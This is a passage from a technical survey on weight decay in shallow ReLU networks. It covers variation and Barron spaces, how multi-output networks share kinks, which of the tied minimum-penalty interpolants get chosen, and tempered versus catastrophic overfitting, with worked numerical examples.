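Different research communities developed these function spaces separately, so the same or nearly the same space appears under several names. A variation space contains the functions built from a library of simple functions using output weights whose absolute values have a finite total. Bach's convex networks form such a space, with ReLU neurons as the library. Many later papers use the name Barron space, after Barron's work in the 1990s. Parhi and Nowak use the name Radon bounded variation because the penalty is a total variation measured after a Radon transform.

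The spaces differ mainly in how they penalise a neuron v·max(0, w·x + b). The usual Barron norm uses the penalty |v|(|w| + |b|), which includes the bias, so shifting a function sideways changes its norm. Wojtowytsch drops the bias and uses |v||w|, but still penalises linear functions. Radon bounded variation also uses |v||w|, but leaves the linear part of the function unpenalised. This corresponds to weight decay with unpenalised biases and an unpenalised linear term.

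Barron's original measure C_f, based on the Fourier transform, defines a different space, which Ongie and Parhi call a spectral Barron space to avoid confusion. C_f is infinite for functions with corners, so whether a result about "Barron functions" applies to them may depend on which space it uses.

### What the penalty gains over a kernel

A network with a frozen first layer is a kernel method, and one might hope that a cleverly chosen kernel could reproduce weight decay on both layers. Ongie and colleagues show that no kernel can. Every kernel norm obeys the parallelogram law,

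‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖².

If two neurons each have a penalty of 1 and their kinks differ, their sum and their difference each have a penalty of 2, so the left-hand side is 8 and the right-hand side is 4.

The difference matters in practice for functions that vary along only a few directions. Nearly all the curves φ_s of such a function are straight lines, so the absolute-value penalty adds up contributions from only the few that bend. With the squared penalty of a frozen first layer, the network has to spread each bend over neighbouring directions, and the number of directions to cover grows quickly with d.

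This advantage appears in Bach's error bound, described earlier, whose exponent depends on the number of relevant directions rather than the number of inputs. Follain and Bach (2024) point out in *Enhanced Feature Learning via Regularisation* that a kernel method with a ridge penalty gets no such improvement when the target lies outside the kernel's function space.

Follain and Bach change the penalty within each direction but keep the unsquared sum across directions. They build functions from curves φ_s(s·x), as above, but penalize each curve by √(∫(φ_s′)²), a penalty on slope that comes from a kernel. With one input, their method reduces to an ordinary kernel method, but with several it learns the directions, and the unsquared sum favours using few of them. They prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, its expected loss approaches the best possible at least as fast as the smaller of √(d/N)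 and N^(−1/6), where the second rate does not depend on d. In their experiments, it predicted better than kernel ridge regression and compared favourably with a ReLU network. The preference for few directions thus comes from summing the penalties across directions without squaring them, and does not require the absolute value of φ_s″.

*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee, Liu and Ma, 2019) shows that a network trained with a weight penalty can need far fewer examples than its neural tangent kernel, which describes training in the kernel regime. Its example is a classification problem with d inputs, of which only two determine the label and the rest are noise. A network with one hidden layer and a very weak weight penalty, trained to its global minimum, learns the problem from a number of examples proportional to d. The kernel of the same network needs a number proportional to at least d².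 With 1,000 inputs, the kernel therefore needs about 1,000 times as many examples, up to constant factors. The problem is artificial, and the lower bound applies only to this kernel.

Parhi and Nowak proved a broader result in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2021). The data are N noisy values of an unknown function on a ball, and the only assumption about the function is a fixed limit on its Radon total variation. Fitting a network by least squares with weight decay then gives a mean squared error of order

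N^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)),

ignoring logarithms, and no method of any kind can improve on this exponent for the whole class. Methods whose predictions are linear in the observed values, which include kernel ridge regression and smoothing splines, cannot do better than N^(−3/(d+3)).

A rough calculation explains both exponents. The best network with m neurons approximates such a function with a squared error of order m^(−1−3/d), a rate that Wojtowytsch also quotes. Fitting m neurons to noisy data adds an error of order m/N. These two errors are equal when m is N^(d/(2d+3)), which gives the first exponent. With m features fixed in advance, the squared approximation error falls only as m^(−3/d), and setting it equal to m/N gives the second exponent.

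| Number of inputs | Exponent with weight decay on both layers | Best exponent for linear methods | Extra data needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 18 times against 22 times |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 59 times against about 22,000 times |
| Very many | approaches 0.50 | approaches 0 | 100 times against no fixed limit |

The difference is small with one input, so the choice between a tent and a spline has little effect on this worst-case rate, but it is very large with ten inputs. However, these rates assume a fixed limit on the penalty, and that limit may have to grow with d. For the bump with a flat top, the limit grows exponentially with d and the error bound grows with it, even though the exponent of N stays above one half.

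## 2021 to 2024: networks with several outputs

Networks often predict several numbers from the same input, such as tomorrow's temperature, humidity and wind speed. Researchers call each output a task and call training them together multi-task learning. The outputs share the hidden neurons, and each neuron has a separate output weight for every task. When both layers are trained, weight decay makes the learned functions depend on one another, even if the tasks are unrelated.

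### Sharing a kink

In a network with T outputs, each neuron contributes v·max(0, w·x + b), where v is now a list of T output weights. Its length |v| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Balancing works as before, so the smallest penalty for the neuron is |v||w|.

Suppose a network has one input, and its first output must change slope by 3 and its second by 4. If the outputs bend at different points, each needs its own neuron, and the penalty is 3 + 4 = 7. If they bend at the same point, one neuron with v = (3, 4) and w = 1 is enough, and the penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5. Weight decay therefore favours functions whose outputs bend at the same points.

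Bending one output adds least to the penalty where the other outputs already bend strongly. Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2021), in *How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning*, give an example using the vector of second derivatives of three outputs. Raising the third entry from 0 to 1 adds only about 0.0035 to the vector's length where the other two entries are 100, compared with 1 where they are 0.

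For a network with one input and an unpenalised linear term for each output, the representation cost is ∫|f″(x)| dx, where f″ is the vector of the outputs' second derivatives. Each corner adds the length of its vector of slope changes to the integral.

### The theorem for wide networks

For several inputs, Heiss and colleagues again write the network as a sum of curves over all directions s, plus a constant:

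f(x) = ∫ φ_s(s·x) ds + c.

Each φ_s now returns T numbers. If the biases are unpenalised, the penalty on f is

P(f) = min ∫∫ |φ_s″(r)| dr ds,

where the minimum is over all families of curves that add up to f. (They penalise the full sum of squares, so their formula has an extra factor of 2.) Their network has no linear term, so the slope of each φ_s must again vanish as r goes to −∞. The length |φ_s″| links the outputs. If some outputs vary mainly along one direction, the others can bend along it at a lower penalty.

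Their theorem establishes that if the network is wide enough, every setting of the weights that minimises the loss plus weight decay computes a function that minimises the loss plus λP. Conversely, optimal networks of sufficient width can approximate every minimiser of the function problem, which can have many, as closely as desired on any bounded region. With one hidden layer, N + 1 neurons are enough, where N is the total number of target values across all tasks. The main version of the theorem covers networks with several hidden layers and also penalises the biases, which increases the penalty on bends far from the origin.

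### When tasks cannot affect each other

Heiss and colleagues define a model as unable to benefit from multi-task learning if, for every task and every data set, deleting the data for all other tasks does not change the function learned for that task.

A penalty on squared curvature meets this definition. The squared length of f″ is the sum of the squares of its components, so ∫|f″|² dx splits into one integral per output. The loss splits the same way, so each output can be fitted on its own. A network with a frozen first layer and a ridge penalty therefore learns the same functions whether its tasks are trained together or separately. The same is true in the kernel regime, where the outputs are independent under the limiting kernel. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also concludes that, for infinitely wide networks with a Gaussian prior on the weights, training one network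 with two outputs is no different from training two networks with one output each.

Penalising absolute values does not by itself link the outputs either. If the first layer is random and frozen, and training penalises the sum of the absolute output weights, the penalty still splits into one term per output. It does keep the statistical advantage for functions that vary along only a few directions, so a network can find the relevant directions without sharing them between tasks.

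| Penalty on slope changes of 3 and 4 | At one shared kink | At two separate kinks | Do the outputs interact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 25 | 25 | No |
| Sum of absolute values | 7 | 7 | No |
| Length of the vector, from weight decay on both layers | 5 | 7 | Yes |

Heiss and colleagues show that weight decay on both layers lets tasks interact, using an example with two inputs and two tasks. The first task has six points that fit f₁ = x₂. The second has four points, (1, 2), (2, 4) and their negatives, with targets 1, 2, −1 and −2. These four points lie on a line through the origin, so any linear function ax₁ + bx₂ with a + 2b = 1 fits them. With a very small penalty, the second output becomes (x₁ + 2x₂)/5 when trained alone, which is the function with the smallest gradient among these, but it becomes x₂/2 when trained together with the first.

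The penalty explains the switch. For the pair f₁ = x₂ and f₂ = ax₁ + bx₂, the penalty is 2√((1 + |a|)² + b²), which is about 2.53 when f₂ = (x₁ + 2x₂)/5 and 2.24 when f₂ = x₂/2. It is lower for x₂/2 because that function can use the same neurons as f₁.

The definition covers any effect of tasks on one another, whether or not it improves predictions. In the example, x₂/2 is the better guess only if an input that matters for the first task is also likely to matter for the second. Heiss and colleagues acknowledge that mathematics alone cannot establish whether this is the case.

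### One prior, two different functions

Weight decay also has a probabilistic interpretation, which at first seems to contradict the theorem. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that describes beliefs before seeing the data. Suppose every weight and bias has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero, and the targets contain Gaussian noise. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance from the mean. At every finite width, the most probable parameters given the data are therefore those that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the squares of the parameters.

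Random weights also make the network a random function. Radford Neal showed in 1996 that, with suitable scaling, this function approaches a Gaussian process as the width grows, so its values at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. Given the data, the most probable function under a Gaussian process is a kernel regression fit, and in this case its outputs are independent. The same prior therefore seems to lead to two different answers, only one of which has interacting outputs.

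Heiss and colleagues explain that both statements hold because the order of the steps matters. One can find the most probable weights and then look at the function they compute, or turn the random weights into a random function and then find the most probable function. These calculations remain different as the width grows.

A small example shows why the penalty on a slope change is its absolute value if we consider only the most probable weights, but roughly proportional to its square if we count all the weights that produce it. Suppose k neurons have their kinks at the same point, and all weights vⱼ and wⱼ are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. The total slope change is u = Σ vⱼ|wⱼ|. Among all weights that produce a given u, the most probable have ½Σ(vⱼ² + wⱼ²) = |u|, whatever k is. But u is a sum of k independent terms with mean 0 and variance 1, so for large k it is nearly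 Gaussian, and the negative logarithm of its density is about u²/(2k) plus a constant.

The first calculation uses only the weights with the smallest sum of squares for each u, and the second adds up the probability of all weights that produce that u. Typical weights have a much larger sum of squares, but there are vastly more of them. The scaling in Neal's theorem changes the strength of both penalties but not their shapes. With several outputs, |u| becomes the length of a vector and u² becomes a sum of squares, so only the |u| penalty links the outputs.

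At finite width, the outputs can remain linked in the Bayesian calculation. *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (2024) computes the prior for linear networks, which have no ReLU units. This prior is a mixture of Gaussians whose kernel contains random matrices with one row and one column per output. As the width grows, these matrices approach the identity matrix, and the link between the outputs disappears.

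If the prior is correct, averaging over the posterior (the distribution of functions given the data) gives the lowest possible expected squared error. Using only the most probable weights is an approximation that takes less computation, sometimes called "poor man's Bayes". Yet this approximation can share information between tasks, while the full posterior average cannot. Heiss and colleagues argue that a prior with independent outputs is wrong if the real tasks are related, so its posterior average need not be the best predictor. Their argument is theoretical, and they leave the empirical evidence to later work.

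### Fewer neurons for many outputs

In *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023) develop the corresponding function spaces. A vector-valued variation space contains the functions that a possibly infinitely wide network can compute with a finite total length of output weights. They point out that earlier norms for several outputs, including one by Parhi and Nowak, treat each output separately and do not correspond to weight decay. *Vector-Valued Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces for Neural Networks and Operators* (2025) generalises spaces of this kind to operators, which map functions to functions.

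Statisticians already knew the penalty Σ|vⱼ| as the multi-task lasso, which typically selects a feature for all tasks or for none. Here the features are neurons, and Shenouda and colleagues prove that weight decay encourages outputs to share them. If two neurons feed different outputs and are similar enough, replacing them with one shared neuron lowers the loss plus the penalty. Suppose the slope changes of 3 and 4 occur at kinks a distance δ apart. Moving the first kink onto the second changes the first output's predictions by at most 3δ and reduces the penalty term by 2λ. For small enough δ, this reduction outweighs any increase in the loss.

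The experiment used 50 data points, each with two inputs and three outputs, generated by a random network with five neurons. Each trained network started with 150 neurons, and the penalized ones used the strongest penalty that still allowed them to fit the data. With weight decay, 5 neurons remained active, and all three outputs used them. With an absolute-value penalty on the weights, 85 remained active, and without any penalty 130 did. The result matches the theory closely, but it comes from a single small data set.

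Sharing also limits the number of neurons an optimal network needs. Shenouda and colleagues prove that, for N examples and D outputs, the smaller of ND and N² is enough. The elimination argument used for one output gives ND, because each neuron's contributions to the predictions now form a table with D rows and N columns instead of a list of N numbers.

The bound is N² because the N prediction vectors span at most N dimensions. Projecting every neuron's output weights onto this span leaves the predictions unchanged and cannot increase the weights' norm. With 50 examples and 1,000 outputs, the bound falls from 50,000 neurons to 2,500.

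The same argument applies to a ReLU layer inside a trained deep network. The bound is then the dimension of the space spanned by the neurons' outputs on the training data, multiplied by the dimension of the space spanned by the layer's outputs. Both dimensions are often small. Shenouda and colleagues used this result to compress two networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they solved a convex problem to find the output weights with the smallest total length that nearly reproduced the layer's outputs, then removed the neurons that were no longer needed.

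| Layer | Neurons before | Approximate bound | Neurons after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, last hidden layer | 512 | 100 | 99 |
| AlexNet, last hidden layer | 4,096 | 560 | 555 |
| AlexNet, second-to-last hidden layer | 4,096 | 3,864 | 2,369 |
| AlexNet, first fully connected layer | 9,216 | 15,525 | 8,208 |

Accuracy on test images barely changed, from 93.91 to 93.90 per cent for VGG-19 and from 72.17 to 72.13 per cent for AlexNet with all three layers compressed. In AlexNet, the training loss fell, and the sum of squared weights fell from about 1,142 to 957. The theorem assumes that the original network is at a minimum of the loss plus weight decay, but these decreases show that AlexNet was not. The method still worked, though it compressed the first layer only slightly. In tests on random matrices, the theoretical bound was often far above the number of neurons needed.

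### How a second task settles a tie

With one input and one output, many functions can share the smallest penalty. In *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024) proved that adding a second output almost always leaves only one such function. Their result covers networks that fit the data exactly and have an unpenalised linear term, unpenalised biases and at least N² neurons. Joining the data points with straight lines in every output always gives the smallest penalty. It is the only solution that does so unless, at two neighbouring interior data points, the vectors of slope changes are both nonzero and point in the same direction.

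Hanin's rule is the special case for networks with one output. Their slope can only increase or decrease, so neighbouring slope changes often have the same direction. With two or more outputs, the directions match exactly only by coincidence, with probability zero if the data come from a continuous distribution.

The earlier points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) could be fitted with one kink at 1.5 or two kinks at 1 and 2, both with penalty 2. With a second output whose targets are 0, 0, 1 and 1, the penalties differ. Joining the points with straight lines gives slope-change vectors of (1, 1) at 1 and (1, −1) at 2, for a penalty of 2√2 ≈ 2.83. If the first output has a single kink at 1.5 while the second bends at 1 and 2, the penalty is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. But if the second output's targets are 0, 0, 2 and 6, twice those of the first, both vectors are (1, 2), and one kink at 1.5 still has the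 same penalty as two kinks at 1 and 2.

The proof shows that a kink between data points never helps. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the vectors of slopes of the straight lines before, between and after two neighbouring data points. A function with an extra kink a fraction τ of the way between these points has slope s₂ + δ before the kink, so it must have slope s₂ − τδ/(1 − τ) after it to reach the next point. Its penalty at the three kinks is

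|s₂ − s₁ + δ| + |δ|/(1 − τ) + |s₃ − s₂ + τδ/(1 − τ)|.

By the triangle inequality, the first term is at least |s₂ − s₁| − |δ|, and the third is at least |s₃ − s₂| − τ|δ|/(1 − τ). The terms in |δ| cancel, so the total is at least |s₂ − s₁| + |s₃ − s₂|, the penalty without the extra kink. If δ is nonzero, equality holds only if both slope changes point opposite to δ, and therefore in the same direction as each other.

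Nakhleh and colleagues illustrated this with five points and networks of 20 neurons. Three networks with one output and different random starting weights learned three different functions, all with the same penalty. Adding a second output with random Gaussian targets, which contained no information about the first task, made all three networks join the original points with straight lines.

Joining the data points with straight lines is also a kernel regression solution. Among all exact fits, it minimises ∫(f′)² dx over the range of the data, because the average slope between neighbouring points is fixed and a constant slope gives the smallest integral of its square. The corresponding kernel on this range is 1 + min(x, x′) − x₁, where x₁ is the first data point. Because ∫(f′)² penalises slope instead of curvature, the solution can have corners, unlike the cubic spline that a frozen first layer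 gives. The match with weight decay holds only for exact fits. With noisy data, weight decay still leaves a straight line unpenalised, whereas penalising ∫(f′)² flattens it.

### Why a squared penalty reappears

With several inputs, Nakhleh and colleagues found a more general link to kernel methods. Consider one neuron and one of its many tasks. Let v be the neuron's output weight for this task, and c the length of its output weights for all the others. If v is much smaller than c, the neuron's penalty is

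√(c² + v²) ≈ c + v²/(2c).

For c = 10 and v = 1, the exact value is 10.0499 and the approximation is 10.05. When the other tasks already use a neuron, the penalty on a small additional weight is almost quadratic. A neuron that no other task uses has c = 0, and its penalty is |v|.

If there are many tasks and no neuron serves mainly one of them, each task therefore faces a weighted ridge penalty on a common set of neurons. This corresponds to a Hilbert-space norm, the kind that kernel methods use. The kernel is

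κ(x, x′) = Σ 2|vⱼ|·φⱼ(x)φⱼ(x′),

where φⱼ is the output of neuron j with input weights of length 1, and |vⱼ| is the length of its output weights over all tasks. Unlike the kernel of a frozen first layer, this one depends on the data, because the tasks jointly determine the neurons. A single task has little influence on it when there are many others.

The theorem makes this precise for T tasks assigned to the outputs in random order. With probability at least 1 − O(T^(−1/3)), the ridge solution's value on the original objective for that task is within O(T^(−1/4)) of the best possible, with the neurons and all other tasks' weights held fixed. Halving the bound on this gap takes 16 times as many tasks. The approximation of the objective itself is guaranteed only for output weights up to T^(1/16) times their optimal size, or about 1.3 times for 101 tasks.

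The experimental results were better than these bounds suggest. Nakhleh and colleagues placed eight points at the corners of two squares, with target 1 on the inner square and 0 on the outer one. This task alone had several very different optimal surfaces. When they added 100 tasks with random targets of 0 or 1, repeated runs gave nearly identical and often much smoother surfaces. Kernel regression using the neurons learned from 100 random tasks gave a similar surface. They characterised the kernel in advance of training for one input, but have not done so for several inputs.

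*Asymptotic Behavior of Multi--Task Learning* (2026) reaches a related result in a different limit, where the dimensions and the amount of data grow first and the number of tasks grows afterwards. In this limit, combining many related tasks performs as well as fitting each one separately with an additional ridge penalty.

A shared kernel can also be a disadvantage. In another experiment, Nakhleh and colleagues generated 25 tasks, each with five inputs and 20 training points. Each target function was a single ReLU neuron with its own random direction. Networks trained on one task at a time recovered functions of this shape, using five active neurons on average. The network trained on all 25 tasks used roughly 150 neurons, and each contributed to every output. This network fitted the training points almost exactly, but the functions it learned varied in several directions, and it did not recover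 the original neurons.

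## 2021 to 2026: which of the equally cheap functions is chosen, and how well it predicts

With one input and one output, weight decay on both layers often leaves infinitely many functions tied for the smallest penalty. A second output usually breaks the tie, and so does a penalty on the biases. The choice among the tied functions has little effect on how well the network predicts when the data has no noise, but with noisy data it can determine whether the squared error on new inputs stays bounded.

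### The full set of cheapest functions

Hanin's rule, described earlier, identifies the intervals where the tied functions can differ, and Hanin also proved how far apart they can be. If the slope of the data increases at two neighbouring points, every tied function is convex between them. It lies on or below the straight line joining the two points, and on or above the lines that extend the neighbouring segments into the interval. If the slope decreases at both points, every tied function is concave between them and the bounds are reversed.

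Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues (2020), in *Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data*, describe the same region as a triangle whose corners are the two data points and the point where the continued lines meet. In the earlier example with the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), the corners are (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1.5, 0). Together, the graphs of the lowest-penalty functions fill these triangles. Everywhere else, they all follow the straight lines through the data.

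The proof extends the hat-function argument used for the tent. For the four points, let η be the function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, stays at 1 until x = 2, and falls back to 0 at x = 3. Integrating by parts gives, for every f through the points,

∫ η·f″ dx = f(0) − f(1) − f(2) + f(3) = 2.

Since η never exceeds 1, the total variation of the slope is at least 2. It equals 2 only if all the bending is upward and happens where η = 1, which is between 1 and 2. Debarre and colleagues call η a dual certificate because it can be used to prove that a function is optimal. To build one for any data set, they mark each interior data point with +1, −1 or 0, depending on whether the slope of the data increases, decreases or stays the same there, and join the marks with straight lines. Optimal functions can differ only on intervals where the certificate stays at 1 or −1, so there is either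 one optimal function or uncountably many.

### The fewest kinks

Some of the tied functions need fewer neurons than others. If the slope changes in the same direction at r consecutive interior data points, joining the data by straight lines takes r kinks there, but a kink between two data points can replace the kinks at both. Debarre and colleagues prove that the smallest number of kinks for such a run is r/2, rounded up. Only one arrangement achieves this minimum if r is even or equal to 1, but infinitely many do if r is odd and at least 3.

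For five points on the parabola y = x², at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the slopes between neighboring points are 1, 3, 5 and 7, so r is 3 and the smallest penalty is 6. A function with two kinks can fit the points with this penalty. It follows the line through the first two points, then any line through (2, 4) with a slope between 3 and 5, then the line through the last two points.

Debarre and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a function with the fewest kinks in time proportional to the number of data points. It also works when the penalty is strong enough to prevent an exact fit. For a strictly convex loss such as squared error, all optimal functions take the same values at the data inputs, and solving a finite convex problem gives these values. The optimal functions are exactly those that pass through these values with the smallest penalty. Ordinary weight decay does not favor this algorithm's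 result over other functions with the same penalty.

### What changes when the biases are penalised

Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, add the hidden biases to the penalty. As noted earlier, balancing the weights then gives a bend of size |s| at x a penalty of √(1 + x²)·|s|. With an unpenalised linear term and output bias, adding up the neurons gives the representation cost

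∫ √(1 + x²)·|f″(x)| dx.

Corners are still allowed, but some functions whose slope has finite total variation now have an infinite penalty. One is ln(1 + x²), whose second derivative shrinks like 1/x², too slowly to offset the growing weighting factor.

The weight √(1 + x²) also breaks the tie in the four-point example. Every tied function there has a total upward bend of 2 between x = 1 and x = 2, with an average position of 1.5. The weight is strictly convex, so by Jensen's inequality its average over the bend is smallest when the whole bend is at 1.5. The weighted penalty is 2√3.25 ≈ 3.606 for the single neuron with its kink at 1.5, 3.620 for the parabola between 1 and 2, and 3.650 for the function with kinks at 1 and 2.

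This argument rules out two kinks in the same interval between data points, but the choices in neighbouring intervals still depend on each other. Boursier and Flammarion therefore treat the problem as a sequence of decisions about the slope at each data point. They prove that the interpolant with the smallest penalty is unique for every data set. Joshi and colleagues point out that it is also one of the functions that tie for the smallest penalty when the biases are not penalised, so penalising the biases selects one of them.

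The selected function has the fewest possible kinks if no run of slope changes in the same direction is longer than three points. With longer runs, it can have more. For example, the slope increases at four points in a row for the data (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 4), (4, 9) and (5, 15). The only interpolant with two kinks has slope changes of 3 at x = 5/3 and x = 10/3, and its penalty is about 16.2713. An interpolant with three slope changes of 2, at x = 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, has a slightly smaller penalty of about 16.2708, so the function with the smallest penalty does not have the fewest kinks. For classification with one input, where the output only has to have the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1, Boursier and Flammarion prove that the functions with the smallest penalty always have the fewest kinks.

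When the biases are penalized too, the penalty depends on where zero is. Moving all the inputs 100 units to the right multiplies the penalty on every bend near the old origin by about 100, so the same λ smooths much more strongly. The shift can change the function's shape even when the fit is exact. For the five points on the parabola, the exact fit with the smallest penalty passes through (2, 4) with slope 4.8. If we first shift the inputs so that they run from −2 to 2, the slope at that point is 4. Halfway between the third and fourth points, the prediction is therefore 6.4 without the shift and 6 with it. If the biases are not penalized, both functions have the smallest possible penalty wherever the data lie.

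Boursier and Flammarion also trained networks with 200 neurons on a small data set, with λ = 10⁻³ and no linear term. When the penalty included biases, the learned function had two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. When it did not, the kinks were scattered, and the function was almost smooth in one place and had an extra kink in another. When the starting weights were small, both methods produced functions with few kinks. Boursier and Flammarion attribute this to implicit regularisation, since gradient descent treats biases like any other parameter. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether fewer kinks improve prediction.

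Another way to favour fewer kinks is to replace each slope change |s| in the penalty with |s|^p for some p below 1. With p = ½, one kink with a slope change of 2 adds about 1.41 to the penalty, while two kinks with slope changes of 1 add 2 in total. *Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that, for one input and small enough p, minimising this penalty gives a function with the fewest kinks of all interpolants and also the smallest total variation of slope. This method needs no condition on the length of the runs, unlike penalising the biases.

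### Prediction from exact data

Suppose the data come without noise from a function f* whose slope never exceeds L in absolute value. Hanin proved that with N evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1, every cheapest interpolant f satisfies

|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ 2L/N

for every x in that range. With L = 1 and 100 points, the error is at most 0.02 everywhere.

The proof uses the triangles. The slope of a minimum-penalty interpolant f lies between the slopes of nearby straight lines joining data points. None of those lines is steeper than L, so f isn't either. Every x is within 1/N of a data point, where f and f* agree, and over that distance each can change by at most L/N.

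No method can do better by more than a constant factor. A zigzag with slopes of L and −L can be zero at every data point, just like the zero function, and still reach a height of L/(2N) between them. For random inputs, the bound grows by a factor of order log N, because the largest gap between neighbouring points is wider by that factor. Since the guarantee covers every function tied for the lowest penalty, choosing among them can improve the worst-case error for exact data by at most a constant factor.

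### Prediction from noisy data

Joshi and colleagues studied networks that fit noisy data exactly. The inputs are uniformly random between 0 and 1, and each target is f*(x) plus independent noise. The network has an unpenalised linear term, and the penalty includes the biases, so only one interpolant minimises the penalty. They measured the error on new data as the average of |f(x) − y|^p, where p = 1 gives the absolute loss and p = 2 the squared loss.

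An exact fit to noisy data cannot converge to f*, but it might still predict reasonably well. Joining the points with straight lines does so, because each prediction is a weighted average of two neighbouring targets. Its error stays within a constant factor of the error of f*. Researchers call such overfitting tempered, and call it catastrophic if the error instead grows without limit.

When 1 ≤ p < 2, the interpolant with the smallest penalty has an error of at most a constant times 1/(2 − p) times the error of f*, with a probability that approaches 1 as the data set grows. When p ≥ 2, its error tends to infinity. Joshi and colleagues prove the second result for the simplest case, where f* is zero and the noise is Gaussian.

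Tall spikes between data points cause the difference. Suppose four neighbouring points are (0.50, 0), (0.51, 1), (0.61, 1) and (0.62, 0), and the slope decreases at the middle two but increases at the outer two. The lowest-penalty interpolant then continues the steep outer lines until they meet, so it has one kink between them instead of two. They meet at x = 0.56, at a height of 6, although no target is above 1. If the two short gaps were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the spike would reach about 51.

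In general, the height of a spike is proportional to the middle gap divided by the larger of the two outer gaps, so a tall spike needs two close pairs of points with different targets. For random inputs, the probability that both outer gaps are shorter than a small fraction ε of the average gap is roughly proportional to ε². Spikes taller than H therefore occur with frequency about 1/H², and the average of H^p is finite only if p is less than 2. For p = 2, this rough calculation suggests that the error grows about as fast as the logarithm of N.

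Two further results support this explanation. When the inputs are evenly spaced, a spike can at most double the height of the function, so the error stays bounded for every p, even though the noise is the same. With random inputs, the error can also be large at the ends of the data, where the function continues the line through the two outermost points. If these points are very close, the line is very steep. This is rare, but it makes the expected error over all possible training sets infinite, even for the absolute loss.

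When biases are not penalized, the spiked function has the same weight penalty as the function that joins the points by straight lines. The upper bounds on the error for p below 2 hold for all the tied functions. For squared loss, the spiked function has unbounded error, while the straight-line function's error stays bounded with high probability. The preference for few kinks therefore makes the solution unique but also makes the squared error diverge. Adding a second output would normally prevent the spikes, because only the straight-line function would then minimize the penalty.

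A positive penalty also prevents them, without any need to break the tie. An exact fit to the four points above must change slope from 100 to −100, which adds a penalty of at least 200λ even with unpenalized biases. A horizontal line at height ½ has a squared error of 1 and no penalty, so it is better whenever λ exceeds 0.005. The closer together two conflicting points are, the larger the penalty for fitting both, and the more the network averages their targets instead. Joshi and colleagues note that, under mild assumptions, balancing the training error against the size of the weights makes the learned function converge to f* as the data set grows. The near-minimax rate described earlier also applies to this kind of fit, not to exact interpolation of noise.

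### Noisy labels and the number of inputs

In classification, only the sign of the output counts, so the height of a spike is irrelevant. Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, studied how often a network outputs the wrong sign on new inputs when it classifies every training example as labelled, including the mislabelled ones. In their very simple case, the correct label is +1 everywhere, but each training label is flipped to −1 with probability q.

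They assume that the weights and biases satisfy the first-order conditions for minimizing their sum of squares, subject to every example having an output of at least 1 in the direction of its label. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches such weights, up to scaling, if the steps are very small and the network reaches zero training error. When the network has one input and the data set is large, the error lies between a constant times q⁵ and a constant times √q. If the weights are also a local minimum of this constrained problem, the error is proportional to q.

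Around an isolated example with label −1 between two with label +1, the function with the smallest local penalty goes in a straight line from 1 down to −1 and back up. It is negative over half of each neighbouring gap, so each isolated flipped label causes misclassification over about one gap's width of inputs. More data narrows the gaps but adds flipped labels in proportion, so the misclassified share of inputs stays roughly the same.

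The error can approach zero when the inputs have many dimensions. Kornowski and colleagues draw the inputs from the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, where random points are nearly at right angles to each other if d is large. A neuron can then respond to one flipped example and barely affect new inputs, while the biases keep the output positive elsewhere. Kornowski and colleagues prove that the error falls exponentially with d once d is at least of order N², ignoring logarithms, if q is small enough and the sum of the squared weights is within a certain factor of the minimum.

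This result requires biases. If a network with two neurons and no biases fits even one flipped label, it is wrong on at least half of all new inputs. A network with k neurons and no biases that fits a flipped label is wrong on at least a fraction 1/2^k of them.

For 500 examples, N² is 250,000, but in experiments the improvement appeared at much smaller values of d. As d grew, the error of networks with 1,000 neurons, trained on 500 or 2,000 examples, fell gradually from a value proportional to q to nearly zero. In the reported comparisons of width, where d was no larger than 10,000, changing the width from 50 to 3,000 neurons made almost no difference. When q was close to one half, the error stayed clearly above zero even at the largest d tested. The theory does not yet cover any fixed d above one, or a d that grows only in proportion to N.

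### What the penalties of interpolants reveal about the target

We can also learn about a function from the smallest penalty needed to fit its exact values. Suppose the network has one input and unpenalized biases, and we sample the function at N + 1 evenly spaced points from 0 to 1. For x², the smallest penalty is 2 − 2/N. As N grows, this approaches 2, the total variation of the slope of x² on that interval. For √x, the smallest penalty is about √N − ½, which is 9.5 for N = 100 and 99.5 for N = 10,000. It grows without limit because √x becomes infinitely steep at zero.

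Li, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces*, develop this idea for several inputs. Their data lie in the unit ball, and their penalty differs from ordinary weight decay. A neuron a·max(0, s·x − t), with s of length 1, costs

(1 − t)^((d+2)/4)·|a|.

As t approaches 1, the neuron is active only in a small cap at the edge of the ball, and its penalty falls. By contrast, penalising the biases tends to increase the penalty on distant kinks. The weighted space comes from *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks* (2023), which showed that finite networks can still approximate this larger class of functions at the rates known for the unweighted class.

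The paper's direct theorem starts from a target f with a finite weighted penalty ‖f‖. Let h be the largest distance from any point in the ball to the nearest data point. Once h is small enough, every cheapest interpolant has a root-mean-square error of at most a constant times

h^(3/4)·‖f‖.

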